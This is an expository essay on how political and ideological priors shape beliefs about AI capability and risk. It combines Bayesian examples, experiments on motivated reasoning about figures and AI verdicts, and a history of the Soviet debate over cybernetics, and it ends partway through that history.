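# How political and ideological priors shape beliefs about AI capability and risk

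## How to tell a biased belief from an honest disagreement

A prior is what a person believes, and how strongly, before seeing a given piece of evidence. Some priors come with a person's politics, such as views on large corporations, regulation, or whether new technology usually leaves people better off. People bring these views to questions about artificial intelligence (AI), including factual ones about what AI systems can do and how likely they are to cause harm. Political scientists and psychologists have studied for decades how party loyalty influences beliefs about issues such as gun control and climate change. AI is a newer subject for them, and a harder one to study because the facts change within months and many of the disputed claims concern the future.

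It is easy to accuse people of bias about AI. A critic of the industry can dismiss a forecast of powerful AI as a sales pitch, and an investor can dismiss a warning about AI as a pretext for regulation. Little and Nunnari (2025) observe in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* that both sides of a political debate often end up equally confident that they are rational and the other side is biased. But almost any belief suits somebody, and a belief that suits a person's politics may still be true. Showing bias requires looking at how people came to the belief and how well it has held up against the evidence.

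### Capability, risk and policy

In political arguments about AI, people tend to merge capability beliefs, risk beliefs and policy preferences. A capability belief is about what AI systems can do now or will be able to do by some date, and it can turn out true or false. A risk belief is about how likely AI is to cause a given harm, not how much someone minds that harm. A policy preference is a view of what governments or companies should do, and it depends on values as well as facts.

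People's views on what AI can do, how dangerous it is, and whether to regulate it don't always go together. Someone may think AI systems are crude but dangerous, because a crude system that screens job applicants can do a lot of damage. Someone else may expect AI to outperform every human expert and see little danger in that. A third person may think the danger is high and still oppose regulation because they believe officials would make things worse. So a person's opposition to a law is poor evidence of what they think AI can do, and someone who changes their mind about capability may not change their mind about the law.

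*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, covers capabilities, risks and risk management in separate chapters and makes no policy recommendations. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Facts alone cannot settle this dilemma, because two people with the same beliefs about capabilities and risks can disagree about which mistake is worse.

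### Priors and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives how far evidence should move a belief. Suppose a laboratory might announce that its new model can do a certain job. Beforehand, Ana and Ben each think the claim has a 50% chance of being true, and both think there is a 90% chance the laboratory would announce it if it were true. If it were false, Ana thinks there is a 10% chance the laboratory would announce it anyway, while Ben thinks there is an 80% chance.

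Now the announcement comes. Imagine 100 such claims, 50 true and 50 false. By Ana's reckoning the laboratory announces 45 of the true ones and 5 of the false ones, so an announced claim is true in 45 cases out of 50, or 90%. By Ben's reckoning it announces the same 45 true ones and 40 false ones, which makes 45 out of 85, or 53%. In the compact form of the rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

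The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Ana's is 9 and Ben's is 1.125. Neither has reasoned badly. They started with the same opinion of the claim but different opinions of the laboratory, so one announcement left them 37 percentage points apart.

The same announcement can even lower someone's confidence in the claim. Carla also starts at 50%, but she thinks that laboratories hide real breakthroughs from rivals and bluff to attract money, so she expects an announcement with probability 0.3 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. Her likelihood ratio is a half, and the announcement lowers her belief to 33%. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that sound reasoners can move in opposite directions on the same data whenever another factor affects what the data mean. In the paper's example, two spectators look at an unfinished chess game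 and agree that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and the other thinks Jones is, so each becomes more confident that a different player will win.

People can apply Bayes' rule correctly to numbers they have no good reason to believe. Ben's 0.8 might come from a careful tally of past announcements or from a dislike of the company. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, a review of the psychological research by Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), points out that weighing new evidence against old is a sound strategy only if the old evidence was acquired in a sound way.

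A person who follows the rule also cannot expect their belief to move in a particular direction. Before the announcement, Ben sees an 85% chance that it will come, which would raise his belief to 53%, and a 15% chance that it won't, which would lower it to 33%. The weighted average is 50%, his current belief. Dorst argues in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that real political beliefs often break this condition, because people sort themselves into ideological camps and their beliefs then drift predictably. Dorst does not think polarisation is mostly irrational, but concludes that the standard Bayesian account does not explain this drift.

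### Four sources of political disagreement

Suppose a poll finds that one party's supporters are much more likely than the other's to doubt that AI can do some task. Four different causes could produce that gap, alone or in combination.

Ana and Ben differ in which sources they trust. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, describe a climate sceptic who dismisses a scientific report. She may dismiss it because she wants to remain a sceptic, or because she has long had little faith in scientists and is trying to get the answer right. She ends with the same belief either way. Druckman and McGrath found that most of the climate studies others had read as proof of the first explanation fitted the second equally well. The difference matters in practice because someone who distrusts a source may listen to another one, while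 someone attached to the conclusion will find fault with that one too.

A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders about what its supporters should think on an issue. Few people have time to study AI, so following politicians whose judgement they generally share is a reasonable shortcut, though they can do without it when they know more. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* reports two large experiments in which information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, whereas thinking harder did not by itself.

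Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether it supports a conclusion one wants, without noticing. This lack of awareness separates it from lying. According to Hutmacher and colleagues, people who reason this way still want to appear objective, so they look for respectable reasons, such as a flaw in the method or a more flattering comparison. Motivated reasoning is hard to detect because partisans usually already believe what they want to be true, but experiments have isolated it. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler 2020) found that Americans put more trust in messages that favored their party, although the messages gave them no rational reason to.

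The poll may also not have measured belief at all. In expressive responding, which political scientists also call cheerleading, people give survey answers that show loyalty to their side instead of what they believe. Researchers look for it by paying for correct answers. *The Nature of Beliefs* (Livingston, 2023) describes an experiment in which Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar offered 50 cents, reasoning that money would change the answers of cheerleaders but not those of sincere believers. The gaps between the parties were largely sincere, according to *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (Dolan, 2020). Whether that is also true of beliefs about AI is uncertain. Researchers can pay for correct answers about what a model does today, but not about the chance of a catastrophe in 2035, because nobody yet knows the correct answer.

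### The cue, scrutiny and error tests

No single observation tells these sources apart, but three tests narrow the possibilities, provided one applies them to friends and opponents alike.

The cue test is to check whether a group's belief moves when its leaders change position but the evidence stays the same. If it does, the belief depends on the leaders, but it isn't necessarily biased, because the leaders may have better information. A president who has had intelligence briefings on AI may know things that supporters do not, and they would be sensible to follow. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) makes the general point about experiments that attach a party's name to a message. The name changes more than the reader's motives, so a difference in response does not show that motives caused it. The case for bias is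 stronger if leaders reverse themselves twice and their supporters follow both times, particularly if the leaders had a visible political reason and cited no new evidence. The test is harder to apply to AI because the evidence seldom stays the same for long enough. Between two polls six months apart, both the leaders' position and the technology may have changed.

The scrutiny test is whether a group demands more proof for unwelcome claims than for welcome ones of the same quality. Someone fails it by rejecting a study of AI's benefits because a company paid for it, then quoting a company-funded study of its dangers. Yet some asymmetry is rational. If a kitchen thermometer shows 60 degrees in an open refrigerator, one suspects the thermometer. Hutmacher and colleagues describe two standards. Under one, people with well-founded views may fairly expect opposing arguments to contain more flaws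 and may look harder for them. Under the other, the quality of a study does not depend on whether anyone likes the result. They regard the choice between the two as a question about norms that experiments cannot decide. The test can therefore establish a double standard, but further argument is needed to show that it is unjustified. This is easiest to show when a group announced its standard of proof beforehand and dropped it when an unwelcome claim met it.

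The error test checks whether a group's predictions miss mostly in the direction that suits its politics. Honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the truth, or at least should not line up with an ideology. The test's great advantage over the other two is that it doesn't require access to anyone's motives. However, it does require a fair number of specific, dated predictions. One unexpected technical advance can falsify fifty forecasts at once, and those fifty then count for little more than one. A person who gave an event a 20% chance is also not refuted when it happens.

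A recent forecast by Ajeya Cotra shows what such a record looks like. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates software tasks by how long a human expert needs for them. On 14 January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time at tasks of about 24 hours, up from about five. By early March, with ten months of the year left, a new model was estimated to have reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra works on AI risk, and one would expect someone inclined to exaggerate to forecast too high, not too low. This is only one forecast, however, and the new estimate was imprecise, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

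The error test is hardest to apply to beliefs about risk. If someone gave a disaster a 5% chance and it has not happened, that is only weak evidence that they were wrong, and a warning can turn out false because people acted on it.

### The communities

In Little and Nunnari's experiments, having to argue for a side distorted how people took in information, but learning which party backed a proposal did not. Little and Nunnari suggest that activists and politicians may be more prone to motivated reasoning than the public is, which is a reason to look at organised camps as well as voters.

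Five communities matter most in the dispute over AI. People on the left put equality and limits on corporate power first. The American right includes Republicans and other conservatives, some of whom want to leave business alone while others distrust the large technology companies. Libertarians want the state to interfere as little as possible, including in technology. Techno-optimists believe that faster technological progress is the main source of human good and that slowing it is the greater danger. The AI safety community consists of researchers and advocates who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including its escape from human control.

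The five groups overlap, and people within each one disagree. A libertarian may be a techno-optimist, and a safety researcher may vote for any party. *AI Risks* (Schneier and Sanders, 2023), an early map of the field, divided it differently: "doomsayers" who fear extinction, "reformers" concerned with present discrimination and exploitation, and "warriors" who talk about China and national security. Schneier and Sanders said they agreed with the reformers, which may explain why they gave that group the most favorable name. They also noted that many of the doomsayers were building the technology themselves.

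### What AI systems could do by December 2026

Judging whether someone overestimated or underestimated AI requires comparing their claim with the systems it was about. A claim about the systems of 2023 should be judged against those systems, and a forecast against the systems that exist on the date it named.

Bengio and colleagues reported that, by the start of 2026, leading AI systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. Programming agents could reliably finish some tasks that take a person about half an hour. Cotra's account of the same winter gives a figure of five hours, but for tasks at which the model succeeds only half the time. Two people can therefore quote very different numbers for the same technology and both be right. Bengio and colleagues also called performance "jagged", because systems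 that answered expert science questions still had trouble counting the objects in a picture.

Progress since then has been fast. Anthropic's November announcement of its newest models, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), reports that they solved two open problems in black hole physics and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. The models also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it so that a computer can check each step.

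The unevenness has persisted, though it now appears on harder tasks. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models are still weaker at tasks that depend on judgement than at coding, where a computer can check the answer. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

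How much AI now speeds up its own development is less certain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (range about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Outsiders must therefore take much of the estimate on trust, as Ana and Ben had to with the laboratory's announcement, so it is a weaker standard than a proof that anyone with a computer can check.

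## Experiments on whether politics distorts how people read evidence

In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) showed 1,111 American adults a small table of invented numbers and asked what the numbers meant. The table had only one correct interpretation, so the researchers could tell when someone misread it. Some participants read that the numbers came from a trial of a skin cream, and others that they came from a study of cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns. The arithmetic was equally hard in both versions, so it could not explain any effect of politics that appeared for guns but not for skin cream.

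### The skin cream and the gun ban

In the skin cream version, some patients with a rash used a new cream for two weeks and others went without. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* works through the problem with the same four numbers:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The number 223 stands out. It is about three times 75, so the cream seems to help, and it is also about twice the 107 below it. Both comparisons mislead. Comparing 223 with 75 leaves out the patients who had no cream, some of whom recovered anyway. Comparing 223 with 107 ignores the fact that more than twice as many patients used the cream as went without. The right method is to compare the share of each group that got better:

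with the cream: 223 ÷ (223 + 75) = 75%

without the cream: 107 ÷ (107 + 21) = 84%

Patients who used the cream were therefore less likely to recover. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer. For other participants, they swapped the column headings, so the correct conclusion from the same numbers was that the cream worked.

In the gun version, the rows separated cities with a ban from those without one, and the columns separated cities where crime fell from those where it rose. When the column containing 223 was headed "decrease in crime", the correct answer was that cities with a ban were more likely to see crime rise, which many conservatives would expect. When the headings were swapped, the correct answer was the opposite, which many liberals would expect.

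Overall, 59% of participants got the problem wrong. Kahan and colleagues had also tested participants' numeracy, their ability and readiness to reason with numbers. In the skin cream versions, more numerate participants did better, though only 48% of the more numerate half of the sample were right. Liberals and conservatives did equally well on these versions.

When the data were about guns, people were more likely to answer correctly if the data favoured their political side. The gap was 25 percentage points among people with low numeracy scores (margin of error 10 points) and 45 points among those with high scores (margin 14). Numerate conservatives were 21 points more likely than less numerate ones to recognise that crime had risen under a ban, and numerate liberals were 32 points more likely than less numerate ones to recognise that it had fallen. When the correct answer was unwelcome,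 numerate people on either side were not clearly better at finding it than less numerate ones.

Kahan and colleagues explain this by suggesting that people stop checking when their first impression suits their politics. A liberal who is good with numbers sees 223 cities where crime fell after a ban, accepts the welcome first impression, and gets the answer wrong. If the headings are swapped, her first impression is that bans increase crime, so she works out the percentages and gets it right. A numerate conservative does the reverse. This is the double standard that the scrutiny test is designed to detect, and here differences in the quality of the evidence can't explain it.

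They call the tendency identity-protective cognition and argue that it can make sense for the individual. One citizen's opinion about gun laws has almost no effect on crime, but citizens who hold an opinion their group rejects may lose friends. They also think the tendency is rare, because few factual questions come to signal group membership. Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics work, for example. On this theory, people would misread evidence about AI along party lines only if opinions about AI had come to signal which party a person supports.

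Kahan and colleagues also found, though they had not predicted it, that a person of average politics and numeracy was 26 percentage points more likely to solve the gun problem when the data showed the ban failing. They suggest that many people of all political views already expected bans to fail. If so, that expectation affected people's arithmetic independently of party loyalty, and it may also have contributed to the results of the partisan comparison.

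### Judging a test by who does well on it

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* (2013), Kahan gave 1,750 American adults three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Ten cents comes to mind first, but the answer is five cents, and only 13% got it right. Psychologists use these puzzles to measure cognitive reflection, the habit of checking one's first thought. Kahan found no meaningful relationship between scores and conservatism, although some researchers had expected conservatives to do worse.

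Participants then rated, from 1 to 6, how far they agreed that the test was good evidence of a person's open-mindedness. Before they did so, Kahan told some of them that people who accept climate change tend to score higher, and told others that climate sceptics do. The average ratings were:

| What participants heard | Left-leaning participants | Right-leaning participants |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about climate change | 3.0 | 3.0 |
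| People who accept climate change score higher | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Climate sceptics score higher | 2.6 | 3.1 |

Participants had all just taken the same test. Each side had a higher opinion of the test when told that its own people did well on it, and the two sides shifted by similar amounts. Later work on the number-table task had a similar result. A 2022 study by Guay and Johnston found "little evidence" that conservatives are more prone to this kind of reasoning than liberals, as quoted by Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues, who re-examined the study.

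Kahan also reported that more reflective people were more partisan, but this was clear under only one of the two messages. When participants heard that sceptics score higher, the gap between the two sides was 28 points wider among high scorers than among low scorers. When they heard the opposite, it was 8 points wider, which could have been chance. Kahan suggests that the claim about sceptics was unfamiliar and densely worded, so only careful readers took it in. This explanation is plausible, but Kahan proposed it after seeing the results.

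The ratings are also easier to defend than a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, because someone with good reasons to think climate sceptics are closed-minded has some reason to doubt a test on which they score as more open-minded.

### German adults and figures about AI

Hemesath and Tepe (2025) applied the table method to AI in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*. They recruited German adults from an online panel, with quotas for age, gender, region and education. In one study, 1,692 people judged how well a municipal office handled applications for parking permits. In the other, 2,464 people judged the safety of self-driving cars and the accuracy of forecasts about whether prisoners would reoffend after early release. Hemesath and Tepe registered both studies in advance, which limited their freedom to pick a favourable analysis afterwards.

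Participants first answered questions about their attitude to AI, such as how useful they thought it was and whether they found it sinister, and said whether the government should regulate it more strictly. They then saw a table comparing how satisfied applicants were when specialised clerks or an AI system handled their applications. In one version for parking permits, the clerks had 348 satisfied and 98 dissatisfied applicants, while the AI had 202 satisfied and 41 dissatisfied. More applicants were satisfied with the clerks, but the AI had the higher satisfaction rate, 83% compared with 78%. In another version, Hemesath and Tepe swapped the numbers so that the clerks had the higher rate.

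Control groups saw the same numbers labelled "Municipality A" and "Municipality B". If AI enthusiasts were simply better or worse at arithmetic, the difference would also appear in these tables, which never mentioned AI. Performance on them did not differ by attitude to AI.

| Task | Effect of attitude to AI on accuracy | Effect of views on regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Parking permits | About 20 points higher when the right answer suited the attitude, more than 20 points lower when it did not | No clear effect |
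| Self-driving cars | Similarly strong | Slight and uncertain |
| Forecasts of reoffending | Lower when the right answer was unwelcome, but no higher when it was welcome | Up to 15 points lower when the right answer was unwelcome |

Prior attitudes changed how people read figures about AI by a lot. However, the 20-point effects apply to people whose attitudes very strongly matched or contradicted the right answer, and most participants were nearer the middle. Many were also unsure of the calculation. In the parking study, only 52% of answers were right, when guessing between the two options would get about 50%. Some people may have relied on their feelings about AI because they could not work out the answer, which is a milder fault than overriding a calculation they had already done.

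This is weak evidence about politics. Views on regulation had a clear effect only in the forecasts of reoffending, and Hemesath and Tepe could not measure those views well. They had planned to combine several questions, but the answers were so inconsistent with one another that they used only one. A different question from the same set gave stronger effects in the same direction. The effect of attitudes also did not vary much with participants' political ideology, though the samples were small for that comparison. Disliking AI and wanting it regulated were only loosely related (a correlation of 0.31, where 1 would mean that they always went together), and an opponent of AI in these studies could have any political ideology.

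### AI verdicts that suit one side

In *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, Liu and Moore (2025) tested whether people accept an AI system's findings more readily when those findings fit their politics. Across three preregistered experiments, 804 participants read short stories in which a reliable AI system had found an odd pattern in someone's decisions. In one story, a loan manager was unusually likely to reject mortgage applications from same-sex couples. In another, a judge was unusually likely to rule against companies in pollution cases. Participants said whether the person should be investigated, whether they trusted the AI's judgement and whether the AI was being fair.

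In the first experiment, a shift of roughly one standard deviation to the right in participants' politics (a standard deviation measures the typical spread of views) lowered their willingness to investigate by 0.16 standard deviations when the finding suited the left, and raised it by about 0.15 when the finding suited the right. These effects were small, but they remained after Liu and Moore accounted for how people felt about AI in general. The effects on trust and fairness were too uncertain to draw conclusions from in the first experiment but were clear in the second.

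In the third experiment, Liu and Moore measured people's views on gay rights and environmental protection directly. Agreement with the verdict again made people more willing to act on it and more likely to call it fair, but it affected trust only when the story was about gay rights. Liking AI in general mattered at least as much as political agreement for trust and perceived fairness, but not for willingness to act.

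Liu and Moore predicted a stronger effect among conservatives. In the first two experiments, they found a stronger effect among liberals, but about three in five participants leaned left and only one in five leaned right, so the samples were poorly suited to comparing the two groups.

Liu and Moore point out that such an effect need not be bias. Someone who believes lenders often discriminate against gay couples will reasonably think an odd pattern of rejections probably reflects prejudice. Answers to the question about an investigation also depend on both values and factual beliefs, because a person can believe that a judge favours environmental claims without minding much. The stories were about a narrow program that searches for statistical patterns, and people may treat a chatbot differently.

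### Whether numerate people are more partisan

The best-known but least secure claim from this research is that people who reason well with numbers use that skill to defend their side. Kahan and colleagues estimated that the partisan gap was 20 points wider among highly numerate people, with a margin of error of 16 points, so their data were compatible with anything from 4 to 36 points.

Other researchers have mostly failed to find this effect. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning in a Western European Sample*, used migration policy instead of guns. Participants again read the table in line with their politics, but the more numerate were no more polarised than the rest. Persson and colleagues could not reproduce the result in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), nor could Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2022) in *Rethinking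 the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists several such failures and calls the science "hardly settled".

Kahan's side has answered some of the critics. When Ballarini and Sloman reported a failure to replicate, *Key Insight* (2017), a reply on the website of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, noted that their study was really testing a way to reduce bias. The reply argued that one first has to settle what the effect is, and then whether a study with another purpose tests it convincingly. Kahan and Peters also reported results similar to the original ones from a large online sample.

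That defence does not work against Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), who tested the claim directly in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They covered five contentious issues and used a probability sample, in which researchers select people at random instead of relying on volunteers. Participants read the tables more accurately when the answer suited their politics, which confirmed the bias. But more numerate participants were more accurate whether or not the answer suited their politics, so Stagnaro and colleagues rejected the claim about numeracy that was meant to explain the bias.

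### Motives or expectations

The bias might still come from what people expect rather than what they want. Druckman and McGrath made this objection to studies of climate opinion, and Tappin, Pennycook and Rand made it to experiments that vary party labels. It also applies to the gun table. If a table about seat belts seemed to show that belts cause deaths, any sensible person would check the sum again because the result was unexpected, whatever their politics. A conservative who has long believed that gun bans fail has the same reason to check a result showing that a ban worked. Conservatives and liberals differ in both their expectations about guns and their loyalties, so a simple comparison of the two groups cannot separate these causes.

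The objection is a good one, but it does not excuse the wrong answers, because participants had to say what the numbers showed, not whether gun bans work. A strong prior can explain why someone stopped checking too soon, but they still misread the table. Under Bayes' rule, people should combine a prior with the evidence after reading it. Here the prior seems to have affected the reading itself, which would mean counting it twice.

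Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the effects of prior beliefs and political loyalty statistically. After they controlled for prior beliefs, political agreement still predicted accuracy. This is evidence that something besides prior beliefs mattered, but not proof, because survey questions measure beliefs imperfectly and the unmeasured part of a prior belief can look like loyalty. Thaler's experiment on trust in political messages avoids this problem by using messages that gave people no rational reason to trust one side's more than the other's. Neither experiment was about AI.

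Hemesath and Tepe accept that their own result is open to this objection. Some participants may have treated the table as a claim from a source they could doubt. They suggest varying the source, for instance by attributing the same figures to an independent scientific body or to a partisan think tank. If people misread only the think tank's figures, distrust would be the better explanation.

### Paying for correct answers

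Some of the partisan gap may also come from expressive responding, in which people give answers that favor their party without firmly believing them. In separate experiments published in 2015, Bullock and colleagues and Prior and colleagues asked Americans factual questions about politics and the economy on which Democrats and Republicans usually disagree. The gap between the parties shrank among participants who were paid for correct answers, so part of the usual gap did not reflect firm beliefs.

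It is less clear why paying people for correct answers narrows the partisan gap. Money may stop people cheering for their party, but it may also make them think harder about a question they would otherwise have answered with the first thing that came to mind. Someone who is cheering in an ordinary unpaid poll doesn't believe the answer they give, whereas someone who hasn't thought about the question may sincerely believe it until given a reason to examine it. Peterson and Iyengar, who also paid for correct answers, concluded that most of the gap reflected sincere beliefs, so the size of the insincere part remains in dispute.

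This criticism is weaker against Kahan and colleagues' study. If participants had just ticked the answer their party would like, the less numerate would have done as well as the more numerate whenever that answer was correct. The less numerate did much worse, so at least some people were working on the problem. Hemesath and Tepe did not measure numeracy, and they paid participants the panel's usual rates, not for accuracy. A German who dislikes AI could have ticked "clerks" without looking at the numbers. Since each table has a known correct answer, researchers could repeat the study, pay participants for correct answers, and measure how much of the 20-point effect remains.

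### What survives

The finding that has held up best is that people read figures bearing on a political dispute more accurately when the correct answer suits their side. Connor and colleagues found this in Western Europe, and Stagnaro and colleagues found it in the United States. Both groups rejected the stronger claim about numeracy. Liberals and conservatives both show this bias, and no one has shown convincingly that either side is worse.

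On the better evidence, being good with numbers helps people resist political bias but does not make them immune to it. It would therefore be a mistake to dismiss AI experts as merely more skilled at defending their prejudices, even though the original experiment seemed to support that argument. An expert's conclusions may still be biased, but a critic has to show this from the expert's work.

The evidence on AI shows that people's feelings about the technology affect how they read its results, and that they accept an AI's verdict somewhat more readily when they like what it implies. It does not yet show that the left or the right misreads evidence about AI. Participants in these studies also had no reputation at stake and spent only a few minutes on invented figures, whereas campaigners and forecasters may defend a position on AI in public for years. If Little and Nunnari are right about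 the effect of arguing for a side, the bias could be larger among such people.

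## Soviet cybernetics and American missile defence: politics and beliefs about what computers could do

In two Cold War disputes about computers, people argued for years with their careers at stake, and in the Soviet Union the risks could be greater. Enough time has passed to compare their claims about the machines with what happened.

In the early 1950s the Soviet press condemned cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, as a capitalist fraud. By 1961 the Communist Party had written cybernetics into its programme. The American dispute over missile defence began in 1983, when President Ronald Reagan proposed a nuclear missile defence system that only computers could run.

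### The Soviet case against cybernetics

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), introduced cybernetics in his 1948 book *Cybernetics*. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system measures the result of its last action and corrects the next one, as a thermostat does with temperature. Wiener and his colleagues thought the same mathematics described machines, nervous systems and societies. They also compared the brain to a digital computer, because a neuron, much like a switch, either fires or does not.

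In Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015), Slava Gerovitch, a historian of Soviet science at MIT, traces the Soviet campaign against cybernetics to a magazine cover. The cover, from a January 1950 issue of *Time*, pictured an early American computer with a question about whether man could build a superman. In May, Boris Agapov, science editor of the Soviet *Literary Gazette*, responded by attacking American enthusiasm for "thinking machines". He also ridiculed Wiener, although he knew of cybernetics only from *Time*. Libraries then withdrew Wiener's book. The psychologist Mikhail Iaroshevskii took Agapov's article as a signal from above and wrote two harsher attacks, based largely on it.

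The critics' philosophical objection came from dialectical materialism, the official Soviet philosophy, which held that only matter exists but that life and thought have laws of their own, beyond those of mechanics. *'Mathematical Machines' of the Cold War* (Gerovitch, 2001) explains that the critics accused cybernetics of violating both principles. They called it "mechanistic" for reducing living things and societies to machinery, and "idealistic" for treating information as something other than matter. Their political objection was that capitalists wanted obedient machines to replace workers who might strike, and remote-controlled weapons to replace soldiers who might refuse to fight. A 1954 Soviet dictionary of philosophy, translated in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* (Peters, 2012), defined cybernetics as a "reactionary pseudoscience".

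The charges were inconsistent, since a pseudoscience should not be much use for building weapons. They also did not fit Wiener, a critic of capitalism who had refused to do military research after Hiroshima.

Peters found no direct evidence that Stalin took part in the campaign, which resembled earlier ones against genetics and relativity. The published record is a poor guide to how many of the critics believed what they wrote, because anyone who disagreed had good reason to keep quiet. But the information theorist Ilia Novik thought that some of them attacked cybernetics with indifference and even fatigue, which sounds more like expressive responding than motivated reasoning.

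### What Soviet computers did during the campaign

According to Gerovitch, the critics called the computer a real achievement and credited it with "completely flawless operation", but they objected to using it as a model of the brain or of society. They therefore expected too much of computers as calculators and refused to consider them as anything else.

The Soviet critics also failed the scrutiny test. They condemned American computers for serving the military and praised Soviet ones for freeing people from tedious mental work, even though the first Soviet computers did almost nothing but military calculations. Some critics may not have known this, because the machines were secret.

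The government had ordered two large computers by secret decree in January 1950, the month of the *Time* cover. That September Mikhail Lavrent'ev, who directed the main computer institute in Moscow, told his staff that they were 10 to 15 years behind the Americans and had five years to catch up. Gerovitch's account gives a fair idea of what they had at each stage:

| Date | Soviet computing |
|---|---|
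| December 1951 | A team of 12 designers and 15 technicians in Kiev completes the MESM, the first computer in continental Europe to store its own program |
| 1952 | Three large computers under construction, compared with 11 running and 10 under construction in the United States |
| 1953–55 | The first large machines, the Strela and the BESM, enter service and work mainly on nuclear weapons and missiles |
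| 1958 | The M-40, built for missile defence, performs 40,000 operations a second, twice the speed of the general-purpose M-20 |

Soviet engineers protected this work by separating it from cybernetics. They wrote "storage" instead of "memory" and "data" instead of "information". When Claude Shannon's *Mathematical Theory of Communication* appeared in Russian, its editor renamed it "The Statistical Theory of Electrical Signal Transmission" and added a preface denouncing cybernetics. Even in a secret 1952 report, two leading computer specialists, Sergei Lebedev and Mstislav Keldysh, called comparisons between computers and brains "totally absurd". They may have believed this or may have been reassuring the officials who would read the report.

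Gerovitch argues that by presenting the computer as a giant calculator, engineers gave up its uses in biology and economics. Ideology was only part of the reason, however, because economists would have struggled to get computer time even if no philosopher had objected. In 1955 a commission recommended that the Academy of Sciences' new computer centre reserve at least 20% of its time for unclassified science, but the defence researchers on the commission mostly shared the time among themselves. The cosmonaut Georgii Grechko, who worked there in the 1950s, recalled that nuclear scientists had the machine by day and rocket designers by night, while astronomers got perhaps five minutes.

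### The reversal of 1955

Stalin died in March 1953, and five months later the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device. Scientists who had earned prestige through weapons work now had the standing to challenge the ideologists. In August 1955 *Problems of Philosophy*, a journal that had published fierce attacks on cybernetics, printed an article defending it. Three leading figures in military computing wrote the article. Unlike Agapov, they had read Wiener's book, which remained available in classified military libraries. According to Gerovitch in Nautilus, they made little effort to reconcile cybernetics with dialectical materialism and argued instead that it worked and must therefore be ideologically correct.

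Supporters of cybernetics soon argued on ideological grounds that socialism could make better use of computers than capitalism, because a market has no central planner to use them. A planned economy needs someone to collect information about production, compare it with the plan and issue corrections, which is feedback on a national scale. The engineer Nikolai Matiukhin had already argued in 1954 that a socialist society should mechanise planning as far as possible. Cybernetics also protected scientists whose subjects Stalin's ideologists had suppressed, such as geneticists, who could now call their work "biological cybernetics".

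In October 1961 a group of scientists published *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism* to coincide with a Party congress. The congress adopted a programme that listed cybernetics among the sciences needed to build communism, and newspapers began to call computers "machines of communism".

This comes close to the pattern the cue test is meant to detect. Within about two and a half years of a change of leader, a leading ideological journal had reversed its verdict on a theory that had not changed. There was new evidence, since Soviet computers were now doing valuable work, but it showed only that computers were useful, which the critics had always accepted, and not that brains or economies behave like control systems. On that question, official opinion followed politics. The engineers' conduct changed much less, since they had been building computers all along.

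### The promises of the 1960s

Soviet writers had once rejected every analogy between machines and society, but they now accepted very ambitious ones on little evidence. Admiral Aksel' Berg, who chaired the Academy's cybernetics council, promised in 1962 that computers would solve the problem of "continuous optimal planning and control". The same year Viktor Glushkov, a leading Soviet cyberneticist, proposed a national network to manage the economy. According to P2P Foundation's *OGAS*, the plan called for a centre in Moscow, up to 200 regional centres and up to 20,000 terminals, communicating in real time over telephone lines.

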